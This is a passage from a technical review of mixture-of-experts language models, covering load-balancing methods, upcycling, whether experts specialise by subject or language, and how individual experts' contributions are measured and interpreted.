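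The balance also changes during training. In saved versions of OLMoE and OpenMoE, *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (2026) found an early surge in balance, then a stable period in which experts specialised, and finally a period in which balance loosened.

### Balancing over small and large batches

The balancing loss can interfere with specialisation, depending on which tokens it counts. Developers split each training batch into micro-batches that different chips process at the same time. A micro-batch often holds only a few sequences of text, often from one domain. Many training frameworks compute the balancing loss within each micro-batch and average the results.

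Suppose a four-expert layer has specialised perfectly, with code going equally to experts A and B and prose going equally to C and D. In a micro-batch of code, the token shares and probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so L = 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2.0. A micro-batch of prose also gives 2.0. This penalty is almost as large as that of the nearly collapsed layer above, and the layer can reduce it only by spreading code and prose over all four experts. Counting tokens over both micro-batches instead makes every share 0.25 and L 1.0, its value for an even load. Balancing over the full, or "global", batch therefore lets experts specialise as long as the mixture of text keeps them all in use.

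Qiu and colleagues tested this by sharing the token counts between chips, so that the balancing loss covered more sequences. The table gives their results for models of three sizes. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics, and both scores are percentages.

| Model size / training tokens | Sequences balanced over | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
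|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B / 120B | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4B / 400B | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15B / 400B | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43B / 120B | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

A larger batch contains more tokens as well as more varied ones, and either could explain the gains. To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues balanced over a random sample of the global batch with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. In the smallest experiment, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as global balancing, so the gains come mostly from the variety of the tokens. Cutting the weight of the balancing loss from 0.008 to 0.001 while still balancing over four sequences helped much less, lowering perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159.

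The routing changed too. With micro-batch balancing, experts handled similar shares of every domain, and none received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts each received more than 20% of the tokens in mathematics. Chinese law, literature and instruction data shared many of their most-used experts, which hardly overlapped with those for code. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that selection frequency is their main evidence for specialisation. It measures where tokens go, but an expert that receives mostly one domain may still do several unrelated things with those tokens.

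Switching to balancing over more sequences helps more when it happens earlier in training. A 3.4B model trained with expert load balanced over two sequences throughout ended with a perplexity of 7.383, against 7.199 for one balanced over 512. Switching from 2 to 512 sequences a tenth of the way through training gave 7.283, and switching halfway gave 7.322. Routing patterns therefore seem to form early and to be hard to change later, as Xue and colleagues found in OpenMoE.

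Qiu and colleagues suggest that micro-batch balancing partly explains why studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found experts that responded more to particular tokens than to domains. Wang and colleagues propose undertraining as another possible explanation of OpenMoE's context-independent routing. Nobody has retrained OpenMoE with global balancing to test the balancing explanation.

Global balancing slows training somewhat, because individual chips can still get uneven loads. Each training step of the 43B model took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. Adding a very weak micro-batch loss cut this to 1.59 seconds and kept most of the gain in quality.

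### Why shared directions stop affecting the route

Proposition 2 of Wang and colleagues offers a mathematical reason for the effect of batch variety. Write each token's hidden state as a part μ that all tokens in the batch share and a part ξᵢ that is particular to the token and averages to zero:

uᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

Instead of the standard balancing loss, the proof uses the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and an even split. When scores are small, a softmax over N experts is approximately 1/N plus 1/N times each score's distance from the average score. Averaging over all tokens removes the ξᵢ terms, so only the shared part can make the average uneven. To minimise the loss, the router W must satisfy:

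Wμ ≈ (c, c, …, c)

The shared part must add the same amount, c, to every expert's score so that it does not affect the routing.

In a batch that contains only code, the information that marks text as code belongs to the shared part, so balancing pushes the router to ignore it. The router can use the same information in a mixed batch, where it distinguishes some tokens from others. Wang and colleagues add that the shared part of small batches changes from one batch to the next, which may keep the router from settling on useful directions. They offer this as a possible explanation for the results of Qiu and colleagues. The proof covers only small scores and a router trained only for balance, so in real training they expect the router to weaken shared directions without ignoring them completely.

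They found some evidence of this in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss. Its hidden states grow more alike in later layers, but its router scores do not become much more alike after layer 11, and the router responds less to the main shared direction. Trinity Mini and Moonlight 16B, which were trained without a balancing loss, do not show this pattern. But both were also trained with a different algorithm, and Trinity's hidden states did not grow more alike with depth, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

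### Measuring the trade-off

Specialisation is hard to score on ordinary training data because nobody knows which expert each token should go to. Falke and colleagues, at Amazon, built a small test in which there is a sensible way to assign tokens to experts. They trained one-layer models with 270 million parameters on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Each model had 32 experts and selected four per token, so every language could have four experts of its own.

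They measured two things. Routing purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. Utilisation adds up the experts' loads but counts no expert for more than an equal share:

utilisation = Σᵢ min(fᵢ, 1/N)

An even split scores 1. The loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 from the earlier example score 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.55.

For comparison, Falke and colleagues built a router that assigns tokens by language. It performed worst when it assigned every token this way, because digits, punctuation and names occur in all the languages. It performed best, and better than every learned router, when it assigned only the half of tokens most typical of one language and let the model learn where to send the rest. A partial division by domain therefore worked better than a strict one, even for domains as distinct as these languages.

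Falke and colleagues then compared 98 combinations of balancing method, balancing strength and number of sequences over which load was balanced. When they balanced over one sequence, purity rose only as utilisation fell, but with more sequences models could score well on both. Which of the four balancing methods they used mattered much less. Purity also fell when they capped each expert's load and let the excess tokens skip the experts, a common way to spread work evenly across chips.

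Better combinations of purity and utilisation correlated with lower prediction loss (rank correlation −0.80). When Falke and colleagues trained small models with the same 98 settings on an ordinary data mixture, the correlation between the test's scores and the loss was only −0.28. However, balancing over more sequences still helped a model with 9.6 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary data. Balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 lowered its loss at the same utilisation of about 0.96, with the largest gains on specialised text such as mathematics.

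Specialisation is unusually easy in this test because the eight languages use different scripts. A classifier given only one token at a time identified the language correctly 79% of the time, so a router could reach high purity by responding to token identity alone. Subjects such as law and medicine share most of their vocabulary, so the purity results may not extend to such subjects.

### Balancing without a balancing loss

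DeepSeek-V3 balances the load across its experts mainly by adding an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After each training step, the bias goes up for underused experts and down for overused ones. The bias affects which experts the router selects, but not how much weight their outputs get.

In the toy router from the first section, a token had scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, so the router selected A and B. Suppose B is overused and has a bias of −0.4, while C is underused and has a bias of +0.3. Adding the biases changes B's score to 0.6 and C's to 0.8, so the router selects A and C. It then calculates their weights from their original scores of 2.0 and 0.5, which gives about 0.82 and 0.18.

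This method is appealing because it adds no gradient that competes with predicting text. A bias can also cancel a shared direction's effect on the scores without the router having to suppress that direction. This might help explain why Wang and colleagues did not find suppressed directions in models trained this way.

But the number of sequences matters here as well. When Qiu and colleagues updated the biases from four sequences, perplexity was 8.521, worse than the 8.167 with the balancing loss. With 512 sequences, perplexity was 8.080 with the biases and 8.038 with the loss. Falke and colleagues also found the two methods about equal when both balanced over the same number of sequences. Early claims that biases work better may therefore have reflected the larger batches developers used with them.

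### Smaller experts and shared experts

Changing the experts can also make the work easier to divide. A layer with only a few large experts must send each one many kinds of tokens, so each has to store unrelated knowledge, even when all of them are in use. Dai and colleagues split experts into smaller ones partly for this reason. They also added shared experts so that the others would not each have to store the same general knowledge.

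Less balance also seems desirable when experts are smaller. Falke and colleagues increased the number of experts and the number selected per token while shrinking each expert to match. As the experts got smaller, the best models had lower utilisation. This fits the idea that even use matters mainly because it avoids wasting parameters, since a partly idle small expert wastes fewer parameters than a neglected large one.

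### Experts that start as copies

Developers can create a mixture of experts by upcycling, which means copying a trained dense model's feed-forward network into every expert instead of starting from random weights. This saves computation but removes the differences between experts that start the feedback loop. Identical experts give identical outputs, so no expert corrects an error better than the average, and the prediction loss does not push the router towards any one of them. *Marco-MoE* (2026) similarly notes that the experts start with no differences in their gradients to drive them apart. The copies can still diverge as they train on different tokens, but the first differences depend on the router's initial, arbitrary assignment of those tokens.

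The problem grows with the dense model's training. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) found that models upcycled from more heavily trained dense models started with a lower loss but then improved more slowly. The paper's explanation is that each copy is already close to its best weights and gains little by changing.

Most remedies make the copies differ from the start. Developers can add random noise, but *SPRI* (2026) warns that unstructured changes can damage what the dense model has learned. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) resets part of each copy to random values. With half of the weights reset, its models kept the benefit of the dense model's knowledge and then improved as fast as models trained from scratch. However, *DivMoE* (2026) reports that Drop-Upcycling collapses when the experts are small. Branch-Train-Mix instead trains separate copies of the dense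 model on different domains, such as English, Japanese and code, before combining them, so each expert starts with a domain chosen by the developers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that upcycling may explain why Mixtral's experts specialise little by domain. This is compatible with Xue and colleagues' guess that upcycling made Mixtral's routing depend more on context, since a router can respond to context without sorting text by subject. But we can only infer that Mixtral was upcycled, and micro-batch balancing could have produced the same weak specialisation, so we cannot tell from Mixtral how much either one matters.

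## Whether subjects and languages get their own experts

Most claims that a model has a "code expert" or a "Chinese expert" rest on counting tokens. Researchers run text from several domains through a model, record which experts the router selects, and check whether any expert receives more than its share of a domain's tokens. In some models, certain experts receive clearly more than their share of source code and scientific papers, but there is little sign that any expert handles only one subject. Experts specialise more sharply by language, mainly in the early and late layers.

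### What a routing ratio measures

The usual measure compares two shares:

ratio = (domain's share of the expert's tokens) / (domain's share of all tokens)

Suppose 10% of a corpus is code, and 30% of the tokens that one expert receives are code. Dividing 30% by 10% gives a ratio of 3, so the expert receives three times as much code as it would if the router treated code like other text. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio of 0 means the expert receives no code.

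Studies can compare code's share of an expert's tokens with its share of the corpus, or the expert's share of code tokens with its share of all tokens, and get the same ratio. For example, in a corpus of 10,000 tokens, 1,000 of them code, an expert might receive 1,250 tokens, 375 of them code. Code then makes up 30% of the expert's tokens and 10% of the corpus, a ratio of 3. The expert receives 37.5% of the code tokens and 12.5% of all tokens, which is also a ratio of 3.

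The ratio also has an upper limit. When the load is even, each of a layer's N experts receives k/N of all tokens. An expert can receive at most all of a domain's tokens, so the ratio cannot exceed N/k, which is 4 for Mixtral and 8 for OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. A ratio of 3 is close to the limit in Mixtral but well below it in the other two.

Even so, calling the expert in the example a code expert would be misleading. Less than a third of the tokens it receives are code, and 62.5% of the code tokens are not routed to it. The ratio does not explain why the expert receives a disproportionate share of code. An expert that receives closing brackets wherever they occur would have a high ratio for code because code contains more brackets. The ratio also does not show what the expert does with its tokens, or whether the model needs the expert to handle code.

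### Subjects in three models

Jiang and colleagues looked for subject experts in Mixtral using the Pile, a large public text collection with separate subsets for sources such as arXiv papers, GitHub code and PubMed articles. According to *RouterInterp*, they found little difference in routing between the subsets and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the share of each domain's tokens that went to each expert in Mixtral and OLMoE. An even spread would send 25% of tokens to each expert in Mixtral and 12.5% in OLMoE. Mixtral's experts stayed close to 25% in every layer and domain. In OLMoE, some experts were far above or below 12.5% on GitHub code and arXiv papers, and nearly all arXiv tokens went through the first expert in layer 0. OLMoE used its experts much more evenly on general web text.

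The layer-0 expert may respond mostly to the unusual tokens in scientific papers, because hidden states contain little context after a single attention step. Vocabulary probably explains part of the pattern in later layers too. In layer 7, GitHub code and arXiv papers often used the same experts, one of which received many measurement terms such as "GHz". Another expert, among the three busiest for books, received many words for family members. Vocabulary probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* presents evidence that domains differ even on the tokens they share.

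*RouterInterp* repeated the Mixtral measurement on a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 Pile subsets. At each of the three layers examined, some experts had high ratios for subsets such as GitHub or arXiv, but most pairs of an expert and a subset had a ratio close to or below 1. If each subset had its own experts, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high.

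The ratios cluster tightly around 1 instead of falling towards 0, which is better evidence against specialisation than the fact that most are at or below 1. An expert's ratios, weighted by subset size, always average 1, so a high ratio for one subset forces some others down. A few strong preferences would therefore also leave most ratios below 1.

Complete separation was also impossible. Each token in gpt-oss-20b needs four experts per layer, so 16 subsets with no experts in common would need 64 experts, and a layer has only 32. Similar subsets could still have shared a group of four experts, but that would also have pushed most ratios towards 0.

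| Model | Even share per expert | Highest possible ratio | Result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 4 | Close to 25% for all domains and layers | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 8 | Often far from 12.5% on arXiv and GitHub text, nearer to it on general web text | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 8 | A few high ratios, most close to 1 or below | *RouterInterp* |

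The clear preferences all involve code or scientific papers, which differ from ordinary prose in notation as well as subject. They are weak evidence about whether a model routes law and medicine to different experts, since legal and medical texts look much more alike. Mixtral's lack of clear preferences may also result from upcycling or from load balancing over small batches.

### Boosting a supposed mathematics expert

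Another way to look for subject experts is to find a candidate, increase its weight and see whether the model improves on the subject. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, tried this on ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and concluded that all ten have such experts.

They first estimated how much each token in a set of mathematics questions affected the model's predictions, and labelled the most influential ones "domain-specific". The share of tokens with this label was a setting, usually between 15% and 50%. They then scored each expert:

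score = (share of mathematics tokens sent to the expert) × (share of those that are domain-specific − share that are not)

An expert that receives 30% of the mathematics tokens, 60% of them domain-specific, scores 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06. For each model, Do and colleagues tripled the router weight of the top-scoring expert and tested the model on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. All ten models improved, by 3% to 45%.

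This is weaker evidence for mathematics experts than it seems, because the score doesn't compare mathematics with other subjects. An expert that does the same thing for law questions would get the same score. The formula also gives odd results when fewer than half of an expert's tokens are domain-specific, which will often happen with these settings. The second factor is then negative, so an expert scores higher the less the model uses it. If 20% of the tokens are domain-specific, an expert that receives 30% of all mathematics tokens scores −0.18, while one that receives 1% scores −0.006.

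Do and colleagues report no test of boosting a random expert, so the gains might have little to do with which expert they chose. Some of their other results suggest this. On biology questions, gpt-oss-20b normally scored 76.4%. Multiplying the weights of the 20 top-scoring biology experts by 5 raised accuracy to 78.7%, but multiplying them by 0.1, which should reduce their influence, also raised it, to 77.0%. Boosting only the top five or ten experts lowered accuracy to about 73%. Differences this small may be partly noise, but boosting the best candidates for biology experts should have helped most.

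The largest gains have a similar problem. Boosting chemistry experts raised gpt-oss-120b's chemistry score from 50.2% to 79.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 79.8%, and RICE, which boosts experts associated with reasoning instead of a subject, raised it to 78.0%. Three such different methods gave almost the same score, so the original model was probably failing for a general reason, such as not finishing its reasoning.

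The experts chosen on MMLU-Pro also improved results on other, harder exams in the same subjects. A more direct test of specialisation would be to boost the mathematics experts and measure results in both mathematics and biology. If biology improved just as much, the experts would be useful but not specific to mathematics.

### A "standing committee" of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They argue that a few experts in each layer, which they call a standing committee, do most of the processing whatever the subject. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they sorted into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine, humanities, and business and law.

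For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights over all the questions and listed the top k experts (six for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and eight for the other two). They then measured the overlap between the lists for each pair of domains:

overlap = (experts in both lists) / (experts in either list)

The average overlap between two domains' lists of top experts was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight with seven experts in common have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so two domains in OLMoE typically shared seven or eight of their top eight experts. Two random sets of eight from 64 would share one on average. The lowest overlap was 0.53, in the Qwen model.

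An expert was a candidate for the committee if it ranked in the top k for at least eight of the nine domains. Wang, Xu and colleagues then kept the candidates that no other candidate beat on both average rank and consistency of rank. In the nine layers they highlight, this left two to five experts, which received between 29.7% and 70.5% of the routing weight.

They also disabled the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, and spread its weight over the remaining experts. The model normally answered 39% of MMLU questions correctly. This fell to 12% when they disabled the committee in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in the last layer. Across all 11 layers they tested, accuracy fell to between 3% and 19%.

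#### The last token of a question

These results may reflect the exam's format more than its subjects. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", and the model always has to produce a letter next. The hidden states at that point could be very similar for algebra and law, even if the model had routed the questions themselves quite differently.

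A comparison with earlier work on the same model supports this explanation. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that OLMoE typically used only 12% to 20% of its experts. A single token already uses 8 of the 64, or 12.5%, so almost the same experts must have handled the last token of every question. But Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE spreads general web text fairly evenly over its experts. Both results can be right if the last token of an exam question is unlike most text.

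The share of weight that goes to the committee adds little to the finding that the same experts appear every time. The highest share, 70.5%, belongs to a committee of four in a model that selects six experts per token. If the router always selected those four and weighted all six equally, the committee would get 67%.

The same is true of the study's measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when one expert receives everything. If a layer used only the same k of its N experts, equally, for every prompt, its Gini coefficient would be 1 − k/N. That gives 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for the Qwen model. The study reports 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. It takes the high value for the Qwen model as a sign that larger pools of experts make routing more centralised, but the formula gives a similar increase from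 k and N alone.

Even at the last token, the choice of experts sometimes depended on the subject. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, all nine domains had the same top six experts, but in layer 11 only three experts were in the top six for every domain. Six other experts filled the remaining places, and each was in the top six for between one and seven domains.

Wang, Xu and colleagues do present some evidence from other positions. In OLMoE and the Qwen model, words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly went to the same committee members in at least three domains, while technical terms went to many different experts. They conclude that the committee controls reasoning and syntax, and that other experts supply specialised knowledge. A simpler explanation fits the evidence equally well. Common words tend to go to particular experts, as Xue and colleagues found in OpenMoE, and those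 words occur in every subject.

#### Testing the committee on web text

To check whether the exam format was responsible, Wang, Xu and colleagues applied their method to 1,000 samples of web text in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again found small committees of one to four experts, which took between 12% and 66% of the weight. This is good evidence that the exam format is not the only cause of committees, although web documents may also end in similar ways, for example with a full stop.

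However, the study grouped its samples from ten languages as European, Asian, Middle Eastern or other, and did not sort them by subject. The test therefore shows that several languages share some experts, but not that law, mathematics and medicine share experts in ordinary prose.

The web and exam committees also had mostly different members. Across the 14 layers that the study's tables cover for both kinds of text, the web committees had 28 places, and only 8 of these were filled by experts that were also on the exam committee for the same layer. That is well above the roughly one expected by chance, but low for a group that is supposed to be used for any text. The selection rule may exaggerate the difference, since a small change in rank can drop an expert from a committee.

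Committee membership also depends on how many experts the model selects. When Wang, Xu and colleagues changed this number from eight in OLMoE, the model still had a small committee at every setting, but most of its members were different. Only 39% of the original members remained with six experts selected, 17% with four, and less than 30% with 12 or 16.

#### What disabling the committee shows

The drop in accuracy shows that the committee matters for answering exam questions, but not whether it matters more than other experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not disable other experts for comparison. Disabling a random expert would be too weak a comparison, since the router might not select it at the last token anyway. A better one would disable experts outside the committee that receive similar weight at that token.

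The scores also suggest that disabling the committee in the last layer damaged the model's ability to give a valid answer, not just its knowledge. The model gave no answer to 38% of questions and was right on 3%, or about 5% of those it answered. A model that had forgotten the subjects but could still choose a letter should have done much better, since guessing among four options would give about 25%. One might expect such damage if these experts specialise in the end of a multiple-choice prompt.

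The study gives these scores for MMLU as a whole, so they also cannot show whether every subject depended equally on the committee. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not train any models to test their suggestion that load balancing holds models back by working against the committee.

### Languages by depth

Languages are easier to study than subjects because researchers can compare the same content across languages. They are also easier for a router to separate because they differ in vocabulary and often in script. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) analysed Qwen3-30B-A3B with BELEBELE, a reading-comprehension test that covers many languages with little variation in subject.

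Chen and colleagues recorded how often the router selected each expert for each language and layer, then measured how similar these frequencies were between languages. Similarity was highest in the middle layers and lower in the early and late ones. They note that this agrees with an earlier paper by Bandarkar and colleagues, *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*.

This pattern makes sense if the early layers deal with the words of a particular language, the middle layers with meaning, and the late layers with choosing the next word in the right language. It also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that words with similar meanings in English, Chinese and Spanish can follow the same path through the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b.

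Related languages had more similar routing patterns. Russian was close to Ukrainian, and Chinese was close to Japanese. Chinese and Japanese belong to different families, but Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so routing may depend on shared script as much as on related grammar or vocabulary.

#### Experts that mostly serve one language

Chen and colleagues also looked for "language-exclusive" experts. They took the experts selected most often for each language and divided each expert's selection frequency for that language by the sum of its frequencies for all the languages. Suppose the router selects an expert for 30% of Chinese tokens and 2% of tokens in each of nine other languages. Chinese then accounts for 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.18), or about 63%, of the total. The expert counts as exclusive to Chinese if this share exceeds a chosen threshold, so the router may still select an "exclusive"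 expert for other languages.

Such experts were common in early layers, rarer in the middle and more common again towards the end. English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, had the most. Swahili and Bengali, which have little training data, had more than well-resourced languages such as German, Spanish and French. Chen and colleagues suggest that the well-resourced languages perform well by sharing experts with the dominant ones, while Swahili and Bengali are less able to share them.

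The choice of languages may explain some of this difference. If Spanish and French use the same expert equally, neither can dominate it, so it counts as shared. Swahili and Bengali had no close relatives among the ten languages in the main analysis, so their experts could more easily count as exclusive.

To test whether the model needs these experts, Chen and colleagues disabled them in the early, middle or late layers and tested the model on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages. The table shows accuracy in each language with its own exclusive experts disabled. The last column shows how much the average accuracy in the other languages changed with that language's early-layer experts disabled.

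| Language | Unchanged model | Early experts disabled | Middle experts disabled | Late experts disabled | Change in other languages (early) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% | −1.6 points |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% | −2.7 points |
| Japanese | 85.6% | 82.8% | 86.0% | 82.8% | −0.4 points |
| German | 88.8% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% | −1.3 points |
| French | 86.4% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% | −0.5 points |
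| Spanish | 92.8% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 91.2% | −0.8 points |
| Chinese | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 87.6% | −1.3 points |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% | −1.5 points |

The Swahili result is some of the clearest evidence that a domain can have its own experts. Disabling the early Swahili experts nearly eliminated correct answers in Swahili but lowered scores in the other languages by less than two points on average. The studies of mathematics experts and standing committees don't make this comparison. Early and late experts also seem to do different things. In an example with Chinese, disabling the early experts stopped the model from understanding the question, while disabling the late ones made it mix languages in its answer.

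The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because these layers had fewer exclusive experts, so the test disabled fewer of them. A smaller effect would be expected even if each expert mattered just as much as in other layers, though Chen and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the middle layers work independently of language.

The English results also show that a model can use experts often for a language without needing them. Although English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts, disabling those for English never lowered English accuracy by more than a point, and disabling the ones in late layers raised it slightly. Other experts can apparently take over for English but not for Swahili.

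## What a single expert does

Counting tokens shows which experts the router selects for a kind of text, but not what those experts do with it. Some researchers who have looked more closely conclude that an expert does a single narrow job, such as closing brackets in mathematical notation, while others conclude that it does many unrelated jobs. Both groups reject the idea of one expert per subject, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from looking at different parts of an expert's work.

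### From selection to contribution

The router can select an expert that then writes almost nothing to the residual stream. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, therefore measure an expert's contribution to a token by multiplying its router weight by the length of its output vector:

contribution = gᵢ · ‖Eᵢ(u)‖

In the toy layer from the first section, experts A and B had weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 2). The sizes of their contributions were therefore 0.73 and 0.54, which are much closer together than their weights. If B's output had been (0, 4), B would have contributed 1.08, more than A. If it had been (0, 0), B would still have been selected but would have had no effect.

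The length of an expert's output vector is also an incomplete measure, because two long outputs can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and an expert could add nearly the same long vector for every token it receives.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* uses a similar measure for single neurons. A neuron adds a fixed vector w to its expert's output, scaled by the neuron's activation a. The neuron's importance for a body of text is:

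importance = √(Σ (g · a)²) · ‖w‖

The sum runs over all tokens in the text, and g is zero whenever the router does not select the neuron's expert.

*SAE Interprets MoE* instead measures how much of a particular feature each expert supplies. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the weighted sum that a mixture-of-experts layer outputs. An active feature's strength is a dot product with that sum plus a constant, so it splits exactly into one term per expert:

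f = v · Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(u) + b = Σᵢ gᵢ (v · Eᵢ(u)) + b

Here v is a vector specific to the feature and b is the constant. To get each expert's share, the study ignores negative terms and divides each positive term by the sum of the positive terms. In the toy layer, a feature with v = (0, 1) responds only to the second number of the output. Expert A contributes 0 and expert B contributes 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, so B supplies the whole feature though it has only about a quarter of the router weight.

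In Qwen3-30B-A3B, experts' shares of a feature are much more uneven than their router weights. At layer 30, the three highest router weights for a token average 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, while the three largest shares of a feature average 0.51, 0.19 and 0.12. Some of this unevenness would happen by chance, since the largest of eight random pieces of a whole averages about 0.34, but 0.51 is well above that.

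The same experts also tend to supply a feature each time it appears. The study averages each expert's share over all the tokens that activate a feature, and counts the expert as "dominating" the feature if the average is at least 20%. "Dominating" is a strong word, because other experts may supply up to 80% of the feature. In the three layers examined, 57% to 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, and 85% to 93% had one or two.

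These figures look different from the standing committees that Wang, Xu and colleagues found in the same model. At layer 30, every expert dominates at least 224 features, and the top ten account for only 20% of all cases of dominance. But the committee study added up router weight at the end of exam questions, while this one counts distinct features over 1.5 billion tokens of varied text. A few experts could receive much of the weight without supplying many of the distinct features.

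### Whether sparser routing gives cleaner neurons

Herbst and colleagues began with neurons, because an expert should be easier to understand if each of its neurons responds to one thing. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of code and LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), and simple properties such as containing a digit.

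For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They picked the neuron whose average activation differed most between the two halves and trained a probe on that neuron alone. They repeated this with up to 64 neurons. The concept probably has its own neuron if a probe on one neuron is as accurate as a probe on 64, but the model has spread it across many neurons if the probe is accurate only when it uses many.

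They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) with recall R (the share of true examples that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often scored nearly as well as many. Single neurons in dense models did much worse. OLMoE also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates a sixteenth. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser routing makes neurons cleaner.

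The method favours models with many experts, though. For each concept and number of neurons, Herbst and colleagues trained a separate probe for every expert in every layer and reported the best result. That meant choosing from 6,144 probes for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 256 for Mixtral and 36 for the dense Qwen3-4B. The best of 6,144 noisy scores will tend to beat the best of 36 even if the neurons are equally clean. Models with sparser routing generally have more experts, so this could also account for some of the trend with sparsity.

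The scores are also noisier for sparse models, because each probe used only the tokens that the router sent to its expert. If the load is even, an expert in the Qwen model receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens. A quarter of these, or 78, are left for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense model. Herbst and colleagues also do not describe using separate data to choose the best expert, so the choice may favour experts that did well on the test by luck.

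Filtering can also skew the ratio of examples to non-examples. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of a concept, a probe that labels every token an example gets an F1 of 0.97. Choosing the highest-scoring expert would favour such cases, even though the high score would come from the router's filtering and not from the neuron. Herbst and colleagues note that the router acts as a first filter, but mention no step to restore the balance.

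So the results make it likely that mixture-of-experts models have a good detector for most of these concepts somewhere, but they provide little evidence about a typical neuron. A fairer comparison would divide the dense models' neurons into the same number of random groups and test each group on the same small number of tokens, with the same balance of examples.

Even if each neuron in an expert responded to only one kind of input, the expert as a whole might not be coherent. It could have one neuron for chemical names, one for football scores and one for closing brackets. Herbst and colleagues expect the router to prevent this by sending each expert related tokens, but *RouterInterp* argues that routers do the opposite.

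### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then used a language model to label every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three layers of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. They ran two million tokens through each model in 32-token passages and, for each expert, collected the 40 passages where its contribution was largest. They gave the language model 20 of these passages, along with the tokens that the expert's output promoted according to the logit lens, and it wrote a one-sentence label.

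In a second call, the language model tested the label by judging which of twenty passages fitted it. Ten were other top passages for the expert, and ten were passages in which other experts were active. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many labels for the Qwen model's experts exceeded 0.9.

The labels describe several kinds of specialisation. An expert in layer 1 of OLMoE completes chemical and biological terms, responding to endings such as "amine" in "glutamine". An ERNIE expert responds to conjunctions and promotes likely continuations, such as "alike" or "like" after "boots and". Another OLMoE expert, in layer 4, is active in patents and legal documents. An expert in layer 44 of the Qwen model responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

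The clearest example is expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE, which promotes closing braces in LaTeX. It contributes most at symbols in mathematical expressions, especially single letters such as C and k. Its label had a perfect F1 score. Although the expert works mainly in mathematical text, it seems to track open brackets rather than supply mathematical knowledge. Herbst and colleagues conclude from cases like this that experts are "fine-grained task experts", not specialists in a subject or processors of particular tokens.

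However, the labels are based only on an expert's strongest contributions. If the load is even, an OLMoE expert receives about 250,000 of the two million tokens, but its label is based on 40 passages. The test uses the same 40 passages, so a high score shows that the strongest contributions have something in common, but not what the expert does with its other tokens.

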